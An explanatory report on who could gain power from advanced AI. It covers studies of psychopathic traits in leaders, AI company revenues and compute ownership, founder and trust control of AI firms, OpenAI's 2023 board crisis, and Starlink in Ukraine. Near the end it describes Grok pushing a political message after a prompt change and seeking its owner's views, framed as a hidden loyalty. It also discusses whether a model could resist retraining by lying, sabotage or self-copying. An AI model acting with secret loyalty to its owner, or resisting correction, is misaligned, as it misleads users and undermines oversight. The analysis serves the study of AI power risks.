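### Presidents and strongmen

Researchers studying politicians have mostly examined the effects of psychopathic traits in office, not how common the traits are. Lilienfeld, Waldman and colleagues (2012) used ratings by experts and biographers to estimate the traits of the 42 US presidents through George W. Bush, then compared the estimates with historians' rankings of how well each had governed. Time's *Psychopathic Traits* (2012) reports that the historians and biographers numbered in the hundreds.

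Presidents who scored high on "fearless dominance", a mixture of social and physical boldness, generally got better ratings for performance, including leadership and handling crises. The impulsive, antisocial side of psychopathy had no general link with those ratings, but it was associated with impeachment resolutions in Congress and with tolerating unethical behaviour by subordinates. Scott Lilienfeld told Emory University that some psychopathic traits may be "like a double-edged sword" (*Psychopathic boldness tied to U.S. presidential success*, 2012).

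Boldness is the part of the questionnaire model least related to cruelty, and psychologists dispute whether it belongs in psychopathy. The raters also knew how each presidency had turned out, so they may have remembered the successful presidents as bolder than they were. The study compared presidents only with one another, so it can't show whether they are more psychopathic than executives.

Nai and Toros (2020), in *The peculiar personality of strongmen*, asked more than 1,800 scholars to rate 157 leaders who had competed in 81 elections between 2016 and 2019. On average, the 14 leaders with autocratic tendencies scored lower than the others on agreeableness and emotional stability, and higher on the "dark triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). The University of Amsterdam (2020) adds that individual autocrats differed from this average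 profile, but that the overall gap was consistent and often large.

The scholars probably knew which of these politicians had a reputation for attacking courts and journalists. If they rated someone as callous because he governed like an autocrat, the finding is partly circular. The finding also covers only leaders who ran for election, so it leaves out rulers who never face one.

### No common yardstick

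None of these results can settle whether executives or politicians are worse.

| Study | People | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babiak and colleagues | 203 managers and professionals | Checklist, one rater | 3.9% at 30 or above |
| Fritzon and colleagues | 261 corporate buyers | Questionnaire | 21% at 65 or above |
| Lilienfeld and colleagues | US presidents | Ratings by biographers and experts | Bolder presidents got better ratings |
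| Nai and Toros | 157 election candidates | Ratings by scholars | Autocrats scored higher on dark traits |

Researchers don't appear to have given the same test to executives and politicians. When Sanz-García and colleagues searched the literature in June 2021, they found three workplace samples and none of politicians. They do describe a partial comparison, an online survey of 5,400 volunteers by the psychologist Kevin Dutton. Chief executives and civil servants were both among the ten occupations with the most psychopathic traits, along with surgeons, priests and chefs. But results from civil servants who volunteered for an online survey are weak evidence about heads of government.

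The people who matter in a takeoff are also a tiny and unusual group, made up of the handful who run frontier AI companies and the few more who run states that could compete with them. The rate among managers sent on a training course can't be used to judge any one of these people, and it is weak evidence about the group, whose members rose by founding companies, winning elections or working their way up a ruling party. All the managers worked under bosses, laws and personnel departments, so the studies can't show how they would have behaved without those constraints.

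### Rare leaders and outsized harm

Even if malevolent leaders are rare, they could account for much of the danger. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, point out that highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic dictators were involved in some of history's worst catastrophes. They argue that such leaders could make wars more likely and, with advanced AI, could threaten human survival or cause vast suffering. A malevolent leader might willingly risk, or even want, the terrible harm that a careless one might do by accident.

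As a hypothetical example, if 1% of rulers were malevolent and each did 100 times as much harm as an ordinary ruler, the malevolent ones would do about half of all the harm. If the share were 4%, the average harm per ruler would be 2.5 times as high as at 1%. Existing research couldn't detect a difference between executives and politicians as small as 1% versus 4%. Evidence that psychopathy is rare in both groups is therefore not very reassuring.

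The historical part of the argument is weaker than it looks because writers usually infer dead dictators' personalities from their crimes, which makes the worst criminals seem the most malevolent. A fair test would also count malevolent rulers who did little damage. Sadism is also hard to assess from this evidence, because the checklist and the questionnaires measure psychopathy, and people who lack empathy don't necessarily enjoy hurting others.

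Althaus and Baumann also argue that malevolent people often rise to power. There is reason to expect this when the winner would rule unchecked, because most people don't want to run a country, and fewer still want to run one with no way for others to remove them. Those who do want it will work harder to get it, and the less scrupulous among them can lie, break promises and betray allies when honest rivals won't. *A New Study Finds Leadership Often Attracts ‘Dark’ Personality Traits* (Eaton, 2026) reports research on how narcissism and Machiavellianism influence who seeks power.

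That research is about ordinary leadership, and a contest for control of AI may also draw other kinds of people. Some will join to keep control from someone they trust less, which is how OpenAI's founders described their own motives. People who started AI companies when these were small research groups also chose a very different career from people who join now. If the selection argument is right, the problem should get worse in both companies and governments as the value of controlling AI becomes more obvious.

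In *Risks from malevolent actors*, 80,000 Hours endorses the concern only cautiously, because it knows of fewer good opportunities to work on this problem than on its top priorities. Althaus and Baumann propose, among other things, developing better measures of malevolent traits. A questionnaire would be nearly useless for testing would-be leaders, because they would have a strong incentive to cheat.

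### How well other people screen leaders

Ambitious people usually need backing from colleagues, investors or voters, who can refuse. Craig Neumann, one of Babiak's co-authors, told PsyPost that people with malevolent traits "do not get ahead" despite their readiness to cheat. A newer meta-analysis of 166 samples and 49,350 people, also described by PsyPost, found that more psychopathic employees tended to do their jobs worse and help their organisations less. Impulsive people who alienate everyone around them should find it hard to carry out a plot that takes years.

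This evidence applies best to impulsive and openly hostile people. Someone who is cold but patient and charming could get past screening, and the managers who impressed their companies while their teams disliked them suggest that some do. Landay and Harms conclude that organisations are failing to screen out psychopathic men at all. That seems too strong, since their results show only a weak advantage for such men. But the results don't show effective screening either.

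Boards and voters have different weaknesses as judges of character. A board can question an executive in private for years and hear from his staff, but it may overlook a great deal while profits are rising. Voters see a candidate mostly through the media, though opponents and journalists have strong reasons to expose his faults. Founders who control their boards and autocrats who control their parties can largely avoid this scrutiny.

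Companies also find it harder to act on a warning than to notice one. During Babiak's research, two companies disciplined high scorers and put them on probation, one for fighting with his boss and the other for poor technical work. Both employees took legal action against their companies while still working there, and Babiak and his co-authors did not know how the cases ended.

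## Who has gained from AI so far

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, is making enormous profits. OpenAI and Anthropic still spend more than they earn, although investors value Anthropic at over a trillion dollars. Customers have also gained because AI keeps getting cheaper, and governments collect tax on the profits.

### Revenue, profit and market value

Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, and $65.3 billion of that was net income. Its net income over the last two quarters was more than the $120.1 billion it earned in the whole of its previous financial year. Much of the gain goes to its shareholders, who received $28.1 billion in the latest quarter through dividends and share buybacks.

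Anthropic's revenue is growing even faster, from a much lower base. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) puts it at $16.95 billion for the third quarter, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, notes that growth had slowed. The company also went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the change to a rush for extra computing power. Anthropic has promised to spend another $895.4 billion on computing power over the coming years, equal to 13 years of revenue at its current rate.

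OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Revenue was no higher than two months before and 20% below what the company had hoped for. OpenAI made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter.

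Anthropic's shareholders have done very well on paper. In May 2026 investors valued the company at $965 billion. In November it first sold shares to the public, at $83 each. Anthropic (2026) reported that the offering raised $93.5 billion, nearly all of it for the company. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Several of these companies sell chips or computing power to Anthropic, directly or through other firms, so some of that money will presumably return to them.

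Anthropic's shares reached $114.99 on their first day of trading (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026) and closed at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). They fell 8.5% the next day (Radar Digital, *Anthropic closes US$ 93.5 billion IPO and shares fall 8.5%*, 2026). By 4 December they were about 45% above the offer price (Forlini, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, 2026).

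Journalists reported different valuations for Anthropic based on the same closing price. Bhuiyan (2026) gave $1.3 trillion in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, while the Associated Press gave about $1.75 trillion. The lower figure implies about 13 billion shares and the higher one about 18 billion. The higher count probably includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive but don't yet hold.

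The other large AI companies are harder to judge because they have other businesses. SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI company, went public at $1.75 trillion in June, but Tangermann (2026) points out in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* that SpaceX already had a successful rocket business. Google and Meta use AI to choose which advertisements people see, and both credit it with some of their recent growth, but their total profits don't show how much AI added.

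### Market value and yearly output

On 6 October Nvidia was worth nearly $6 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026). The world produces roughly $120 trillion of goods and services a year, based on estimates from the International Monetary Fund. Market value is what a company's shares are worth at one moment, while output is measured over a year, so the ratio of 5% is not Nvidia's share of the world economy.

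Market value is what investors would pay at one moment for all of a company's future profits, while output is what an economy produces over a period of time. The percentage therefore depends on the period chosen. The same company would be 60% of the world economy if its value were compared with one month's output, $10 trillion.

Market value can also change enormously in a day even when a company's products and sales have barely changed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 and soon returned. *Nvidia Market Cap Adds Almost $1Trln After Huang's Return* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that the company gained more than $950 billion in a single day when he returned. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia adds $1.1 trillion in a single session, a stock market first* (2026) gives a higher figure, taken from a post during morning trading.

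Revenue can be compared with world output because both are measured over a period of time. If Nvidia matched its latest quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion for four quarters, it would bring in about $463 billion, equal to about 0.39% of the world's annual output of $120 trillion.

Comparing Nvidia's revenue with world output still overstates the company's size, because world output counts only the value each company adds to what it buys from others. Adding up revenue would count a chip twice, once when the factory sold it to Nvidia and again when Nvidia sold it on. Nvidia spends about 25% of its revenue on making and buying its products, and most of that goes to suppliers. Subtracting all of it leaves about $87 billion for the latest quarter, which is 0.29% of world output when both are measured over a year. Multiplying the quarter's revenue by four to get $463 billion also assumes that the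 quarter is typical. Nvidia's revenue for its last full financial year was $216 billion, less than half that amount.

| Company | Revenue at a yearly rate | Compared with world output | Latest quarterly operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $463 billion | 0.39% | $77.5 billion profit |
| Anthropic | $68 billion | 0.06% | $0.6 billion loss |
| OpenAI | $50 billion | 0.04% | $13.5 billion loss |

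Adding these rows together would count some money more than once. Nvidia sells chips to a cloud company, which rents them to Anthropic, which sells answers to a bank, so the same dollar from the bank can appear in several companies' revenues. OpenAI's figure is less certain than the others because it includes a projection of how much customers will use its products.

The US federal government collects a little over $5 trillion a year. Nvidia's revenue is running at about 9% of that, and Anthropic's at a little over 1%. A government can also increase its revenue by passing a law, while a company has to persuade more people to buy something.

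### Who has the computing power

A few American companies own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Google owned about 25% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Microsoft had roughly 17%, Amazon and Meta between 11% and 13% each, and Oracle about 5%. Epoch AI finds that these five companies' combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

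Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing power they rent abroad. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling comes close to filling the gap, which would take millions of chips.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, so ownership figures don't show how much computing power each developer uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that amount for five leading developers in December 2025, measured as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. If Google's 5 million were a quarter of the world total, that total was about 20 million, which gives the rough shares below.

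| Developer | H100 equivalents in use | 90% confidence interval | Rough share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 8% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 6% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 5% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 3% |

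The five developers together used less than a third of the total. The rest went to advertising systems, cloud customers and other uses. No developer was close to a monopoly, and the estimates are too uncertain to tell whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind used more.

These figures are already old for such a fast-growing industry. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The ranking may have changed since then, because Anthropic has been buying more capacity and SpaceX has begun renting some of its own to Anthropic and Google.

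The companies that own the computing power get paid whichever AI developer wins. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, which is about a year of revenue at November's rate. Google rents computing power to Anthropic and owns some of its shares. It also designs its own chips and trains models that compete with Claude. If AI makes somebody extremely rich without an intelligence explosion, Google is as good a candidate as any company that sells only AI.

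### How much innovators keep

The inventor of something useful normally gets only a small part of the benefit, and customers get the rest through lower prices and better products. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus used data on nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001 to estimate that American innovators captured about 2.2% of the total gains from their innovations.

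There are two parts to his result. At first innovators keep about 7% of the benefit. Rivals then copy or improve on the idea, and the extra profit shrinks by about 20% a year, while the benefit to everyone else continues. If *a* is the share that the innovator keeps at first, *d* is the yearly rate at which that profit shrinks and *ρ* is the rate at which people discount future money, the share of the total gains that the innovator keeps is

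*a* × *ρ* / (*ρ* + *d*).

With *a* at 7%, *d* at 20% and *ρ* at 9%, this comes to 2.2%.

The formula also shows why the speed of copying matters for AI. Suppose a company kept half the initial benefit of a new model, far more than Nordhaus's 7%, but rivals eroded its advantage in six months on average. Then *d* is 200% a year, and the company again keeps 2.2%. If rivals could never copy the model, it would keep the full 50%. The 50% is an invented figure, but the example shows that a company gets rich from AI by staying ahead, or by releasing new models faster than the old ones lose their value.

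Nordhaus measured an average, and some innovators gained far more. None of the innovations in his data could do the research needed for the next one. His result is therefore a good reason to expect customers to get most of the economic gains while progress is ordinary, but a much weaker reason to expect this once a company's AI is improving itself.

### What holds profits down

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped about 13-fold a year, which is equivalent to almost halving every three months. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

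The best free alternative also takes about three months to appear. Some companies publish a model's weights, so anyone with enough chips can run it without paying the developer. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best of these, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on 3 December. The best American one was about six months behind. A developer that charged too much for abilities that are a few months old would lose customers to these models, unless the customers cared about something the benchmarks don't measure, such as reliability.

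Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are so closely matched that a company can also stop gaining from a lead very quickly, as OpenAI's flat revenue after a disappointing model suggests.

Competition has hurt profits much more than sales. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, even as the price of any given AI ability collapsed, because customers bought far more AI and paid extra for newer models.

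### What could let companies keep more

AI chips are scarce, so their sellers can charge high prices. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of every dollar of revenue after production costs. This is the clearest sign so far that a company in the AI business can keep a large share of the money, even though Google, Amazon and Huawei now design their own chips.

Few newcomers could afford to compete with the leading AI companies. Epoch AI reports that spending on AI equipment and buildings is approaching $1 trillion a year. Even a start-up with a good idea would have trouble competing with a company like Anthropic, which has reserved hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips. But those commitments also make Anthropic vulnerable, because it may have to pay for the chips even if customers stop buying its products.

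A company can also keep its best models for itself. Rivals can't easily copy a model they can't use, so the company's advantage would erode more slowly, and in an intelligence explosion a lead of the same length would be worth far more. The company's accounts would show the cost of such a model but no sales from it, so a company that was pulling far ahead might look less profitable than one selling access to all its models.

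### What governments get

A tax on profits gives a government something like a non-voting share in every profitable company. The US federal rate of 21%, applied to all of Nvidia's latest quarterly operating profit, would yield about $16 billion, or $65 billion over a year if profits stayed at that level. Nvidia's actual bill will differ because it depends on deductions and on which countries tax the profits. OpenAI and Anthropic probably pay little tax on profits while they make losses, and they can often use those losses to reduce later tax bills.

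Governments also tax the employees' pay and the gains that investors make when they sell shares. But a worker who loses a job to AI stops paying income tax. Whether a government gains overall then depends on whether it can tax the resulting profits, which is hard for a country whose companies rent all their AI from the United States.

Some governments own shares in chipmakers and AI developers. Intel announced in August 2025 that the US government would take a 9.9% stake for $8.9 billion, without a seat on the board. Taiwan's National Development Fund has long owned about 6% of TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, and Chinese state bodies hold large stakes in SMIC, China's biggest chipmaker. Singapore's GIC and Abu Dhabi's MGX, both state-owned investment funds, helped lead a $30 billion investment in Anthropic in February 2026. OpenAI was reported in July to be in talks about giving the US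 government 5% of the company.

The government can also take a share of AI revenue in other ways. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China if the United States received 25% of the revenue. This gives Washington a financial reason to allow sales it had restricted for security reasons.

Governments also gain as customers. Anthropic's Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, is about 0.3% of a year's revenue at the company's current rate. The money matters little to either side. An army benefits from what the AI lets it do, such as reading intelligence faster than an enemy can, a benefit that doesn't appear in any company's accounts. Comparing dollars therefore understates what states have gained, especially politically.

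### From wealth to control

These figures all come from before a takeoff, when companies still need customers, staff and investors. They are good evidence of how the business works now, but not of what would happen if AI did most of the world's work. If Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in each of the next two years, it would reach about $10 trillion a year, nearly twice what the US federal government collects. But growth has already slowed, and OpenAI went two months without any, so such a projection could soon prove wrong.

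Even $10 trillion would not give a company control over anyone unless somebody could direct the money and officials needed the company's products or support too much to use their powers against it.

Nvidia has made more money from AI than any other company in the table, but it still needs the US government's permission to export its best chips. When the United States tightened its rules on the H20, a weaker chip designed for China, official exports paused, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power. The United States later permitted sales of the H200, which suggests that a rich company may be able to persuade a government to change its policy, though the government made both decisions.

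## Who controls the AI companies

A company's money and AI give power to whoever controls the company. One man controls Meta, and another controls SpaceX. Alphabet's two founders can outvote all other shareholders if they agree, while at Anthropic and OpenAI a separate body chooses most or all of the directors. Those directors have the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, but when OpenAI's board did so in 2023, he was back within five days.

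### How founders outvote everyone else

Most companies give each share one vote. Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX also have shares with ten votes each, which mostly belong to their founders. If a founder owns a fraction *s* of the stock, all of it in ten-vote shares, and everyone else has ordinary shares, the founder's portion of the votes is

10*s* / (1 + 9*s*).

This is more than half once *s* passes 1/11, or about 9%, so a founder can sell 90% of a company and still control it.

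Meta (2026) told its shareholders that Mark Zuckerberg had 60.8% of the votes on 1 April, and its share counts imply that he owned about 13.5% of the stock. He is an at-will employee, so the board can dismiss him at any time, but the directors need his votes to keep their seats. PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* reproduces a shareholder proposal that Meta publish voting results separately for each class of share. The totals combine his votes with everyone else's, which makes it hard to see how many other shareholders disagree with him.

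Elon Musk has an even firmer hold on SpaceX, which bought his AI company, xAI, in February 2026. He had 85.1% of the votes before SpaceX went public, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Fortune (2026) describes a letter from investors complaining that only holders of the ten-vote shares can remove him as chief executive, as chairman or from the board. Musk controls those shares, so he can't be removed without his consent. Holders of these shares also elect a majority of the board on their own, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so Musk could give up his majority of the total votes and still choose most of the directors.

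Alphabet, which owns Google, is different because the people with most of the votes don't run the company. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have about 52% of the votes with less than 11% of the stock, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Together they could replace the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, but neither has a majority alone. Other shareholders have very little say. At the annual meeting in June 2026, all ten of their proposals failed.

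Founders defend these arrangements as protection against impatient investors, and investors have often done well from them. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites data on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Over their first three years, those with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. These returns are a good answer to shareholders' worries, but they don't help people who own no shares, who would make up most of the victims of a power grab.

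| Company | Who has the most votes | Their votes | Their stock | Who chooses the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 60.8% | 13.5% | Zuckerberg |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | About 52% | Under 11% | Page and Brin, if they agree |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Elon Musk | 85.1% before the share sale | About 42% | Musk |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders, as a group | 50.1% | About 10% | A trust chooses four directors and the founders three |
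| OpenAI | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation | Special rights over the board | About 26% in October 2025 | The foundation |

### Anthropic's founders and its trust

When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it gave seven co-founders joint control of a special share. The share carries 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits, and the company can't dilute it by issuing more stock. Lichtenberg explains that if a majority of the founders can't agree, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share disappears if fewer than three of the seven remain in the group for 90 days. The group leaves out Ben Mann, whom Anthropic still calls a co-founder, as Dina (2026) notes in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*.

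Dario Amodei can't control Anthropic's votes alone, as Zuckerberg and Musk can at their companies. He would need the votes of at least three of the other six founders, one of whom is his sister Daniela, the company's president.

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors, although one of its choices needs an additional approval. The seven founders decide the other three through their share, so even together they can't choose most of the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as insulated from any financial interest in the company. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock but have no vote on general matters.

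The trustees can't give orders to anyone who works on Claude. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that Anthropic's filing denies them authority over daily management and strategy. If they thought Amodei was abusing his position, they would have to persuade the directors to dismiss him, or replace directors who refused. That could work well over several months, but it would be much too slow if AI were improving ten times as fast as now and the abuse took a few weeks.

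The trust is also largely closed to outsiders. Existing trustees choose new ones and can renew their own one-year terms without limit. They must notify a board committee before appointing anyone, and Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report republished by KSL. Most listed companies would need independent directors on such a committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board. A right to notice is weaker than a veto, so her seat gives her information about the trustees more than power over them. The agreement that governs the trust isn't public, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), so outsiders can't check exactly how trustees might lose their authority.

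Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic's founders could overrule its trust with the employees' support. Employees have their own class of shares, which lets them vote on certain protections. He also considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The backgrounds of its four current members, in global health, national security, central banking and physics, support this view. However, someone who has run a central bank may be better than a machine-learning expert at standing up to a president or a chief executive.

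Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that allows directors to weigh the public interest against profit. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that the founders devised the trust themselves and added it to this form. The trust makes a takeover by one person clearly harder at Anthropic than at Meta or SpaceX. But the trustees have never had to dismiss a popular chief executive, which proved difficult for OpenAI's directors.

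### Five days at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the right to do so because a non-profit controlled OpenAI, and its directors had a duty to the organisation's mission and did not answer to shareholders.

By Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed it too and said he regretted his part. Many of the staff also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors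 who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and misrepresented what was happening at the company. She said the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman hadn't told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. Altman replied that he disagreed very significantly with her recollection.

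The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust, not from concern about product safety or finances. It also found that the old board had been entitled to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct hadn't required it. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders can't judge how well the evidence supports these findings.

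In sworn testimony in October 2025, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He also said that much of his evidence had come from one colleague, Mira Murati, and that the inexperienced board had rushed the process. His testimony supports Toner's claim that distrust had long been building. It also makes the directors look badly prepared, which may be one reason they lost.

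Someone who believes Altman's account can regard his return as a success, in which staff corrected a hasty board. On Toner's account, the board could neither trust its chief executive nor remove him. Either way, the directors had all the legal power and lost to people who had none but whom the company couldn't do without. Microsoft had no seat on the board. Anthropic's suppliers have no general vote either, but their contracts give them some say over when Anthropic can draw on financing. Zinner sees no evidence that they have used this as pressure.

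The staff had so much influence because OpenAI needed them. Sutskever and Greg Brockman had warned Musk in 2017 emails that this kind of leverage wouldn't last once the company was close to AGI. If AI systems did the research, a board could dismiss a chief executive without worrying about mass resignations, as long as the systems obeyed the board. If they obeyed the chief executive instead, he could get his job back without the support of 700 employees.

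### What the restructuring changed

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, after negotiating with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26% of the stock. Microsoft had about 27%, and employees and other investors had the rest.

OpenAI's foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them at any time, so the non-profit's leaders kept their power over the chief executive, though they now exercise it through a second board. The directors' duties changed more. The old board had to consider only the mission, while the new company's directors must also consider shareholders' financial interests. Delaware's attorney general secured an exception for safety and security decisions, in which directors must still consider only the mission. The company's cap on investors' profits is gone.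 A safety committee of the foundation can stop OpenAI from releasing a model.

When the new structure took effect, everyone on the foundation's board, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. The foundation is meant to be able to remove the company's directors, but this would be awkward because they are mostly the same people. The power to stop a release also does little about a model that the company uses only internally.

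After the restructuring, staff can still leave and partners can still offer them jobs, which is what defeated the board in 2023. Directors also have to consider the interests of more shareholders, which has probably made it harder to dismiss a successful chief executive.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Musk's decisions about Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, show what can happen when an army depends on a company that one man controls. Ukraine's army came to rely on Starlink soon after Russia invaded in February 2022.

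Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) first reported that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage near Crimea that September, as Ukrainian drone boats approached the Russian fleet. Musk replied that there had been no coverage to switch off. He said Ukraine had made an emergency request to extend the service to Sevastopol, the fleet's base, and he had refused because agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson then corrected himself, explaining that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed the service already covered the area. Musk also said he would have switched on coverage if the US president had ordered him to.

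In July 2025 Reuters reported a more serious episode. Three people familiar with it said that Musk had ordered Starlink shut down in late September 2022 in parts of Ukraine, including Kherson, where Ukrainian troops were advancing. At least a hundred terminals lost service, and a Ukrainian official said this caused an attempt to surround Russian forces to fail. Reuters' sources thought Musk feared a nuclear response from Russia if Ukraine advanced too far. A SpaceX spokesperson called the report inaccurate without saying which parts. A few months before the report, Musk had written that Ukraine's whole front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off, and that he would never do it.

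The Kherson report relies on unnamed sources and SpaceX disputes it, so it's weaker evidence than the Crimea episode, where Musk and Isaacson now agree on the main facts. Even by Musk's account, a private citizen decided whether a country at war could carry out an attack. His fear of escalation was reasonable, and some American officials shared it. But he didn't have to convince a legislature, an ally or even his own board.

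In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had a contract with SpaceX to provide Starlink in Ukraine. The contract gave it a say over the service that it had lacked while SpaceX was acting on its own terms. A government that buys AI for its army could put similar terms in its contracts in advance, but it would still need another supplier, or AI of its own, in case the company broke those terms.

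### Grok and its owner

In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X, Musk's social network. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had often posted on the subject. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the instructions it receives before each conversation. According to the company, the change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which broke company policy. xAI didn't say who was responsible, but promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a team to monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock.

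Two months later, users found that xAI's new model, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before giving an opinion on a controversial subject. The programmer Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and saw it look up what Musk had written. He found nothing in the prompt telling it to do this. xAI said the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and that xAI had built it, so it looked for the company's or Musk's views to match them. xAI then changed the prompt.

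Nobody has shown that Musk ordered either behaviour, but both resemble a secret loyalty in a small, clumsy form. In May, one person with access made a widely used chatbot push a political message, and the company's review process didn't stop it. In July, if xAI's explanation is right, the model favoured its owner's views without any instruction. A company might therefore have to train its models to treat the owner like anyone else.

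Users caught both problems quickly because Grok gave strange answers in public and showed its searches. A loyalty that appeared only in rare, important situations, such as a decision about whom to promote in a ministry, would be much harder to notice.

### What the rules for models say about power

Anthropic published its model spec, which it calls Claude's constitution, in January 2026. It forbids Claude to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, an army or the economy, whatever the instructions or arguments. Anthropic lists itself among the groups that might try. Like Forethought, Anthropic reasons that a power grab needs many people's cooperation, and it wants Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse to help.

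Claude is supposed to judge legitimacy by how someone is gaining power, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check them, and whether they are acting openly. These tests leave a lot to judgement, and the executive in Forethought's story of the drone coup would pass most of them until the last step.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including human agency. Models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. The 2025 edition was more specific about power. In it, OpenAI promised not to let anyone use its models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life, and told the models not to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal of their own. A promise about what OpenAI will allow protects people from its customers more than from OpenAI itself, so Anthropic's explicit mention of itself is valuable.

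Even Anthropic's rule has two gaps. First, the constitution covers the Claude models that Anthropic offers for general use, and Anthropic says that some specialised models don't fully fit it. People concerned about exclusive access worry most about models the public never sees. Second, Anthropic tells Claude not to resist retraining, even when it has strong evidence of serious misconduct at the company. Claude may refuse to help, but it may not lie, sabotage work or copy itself elsewhere, so an executive who controlled the training could train Claude to stop refusing.

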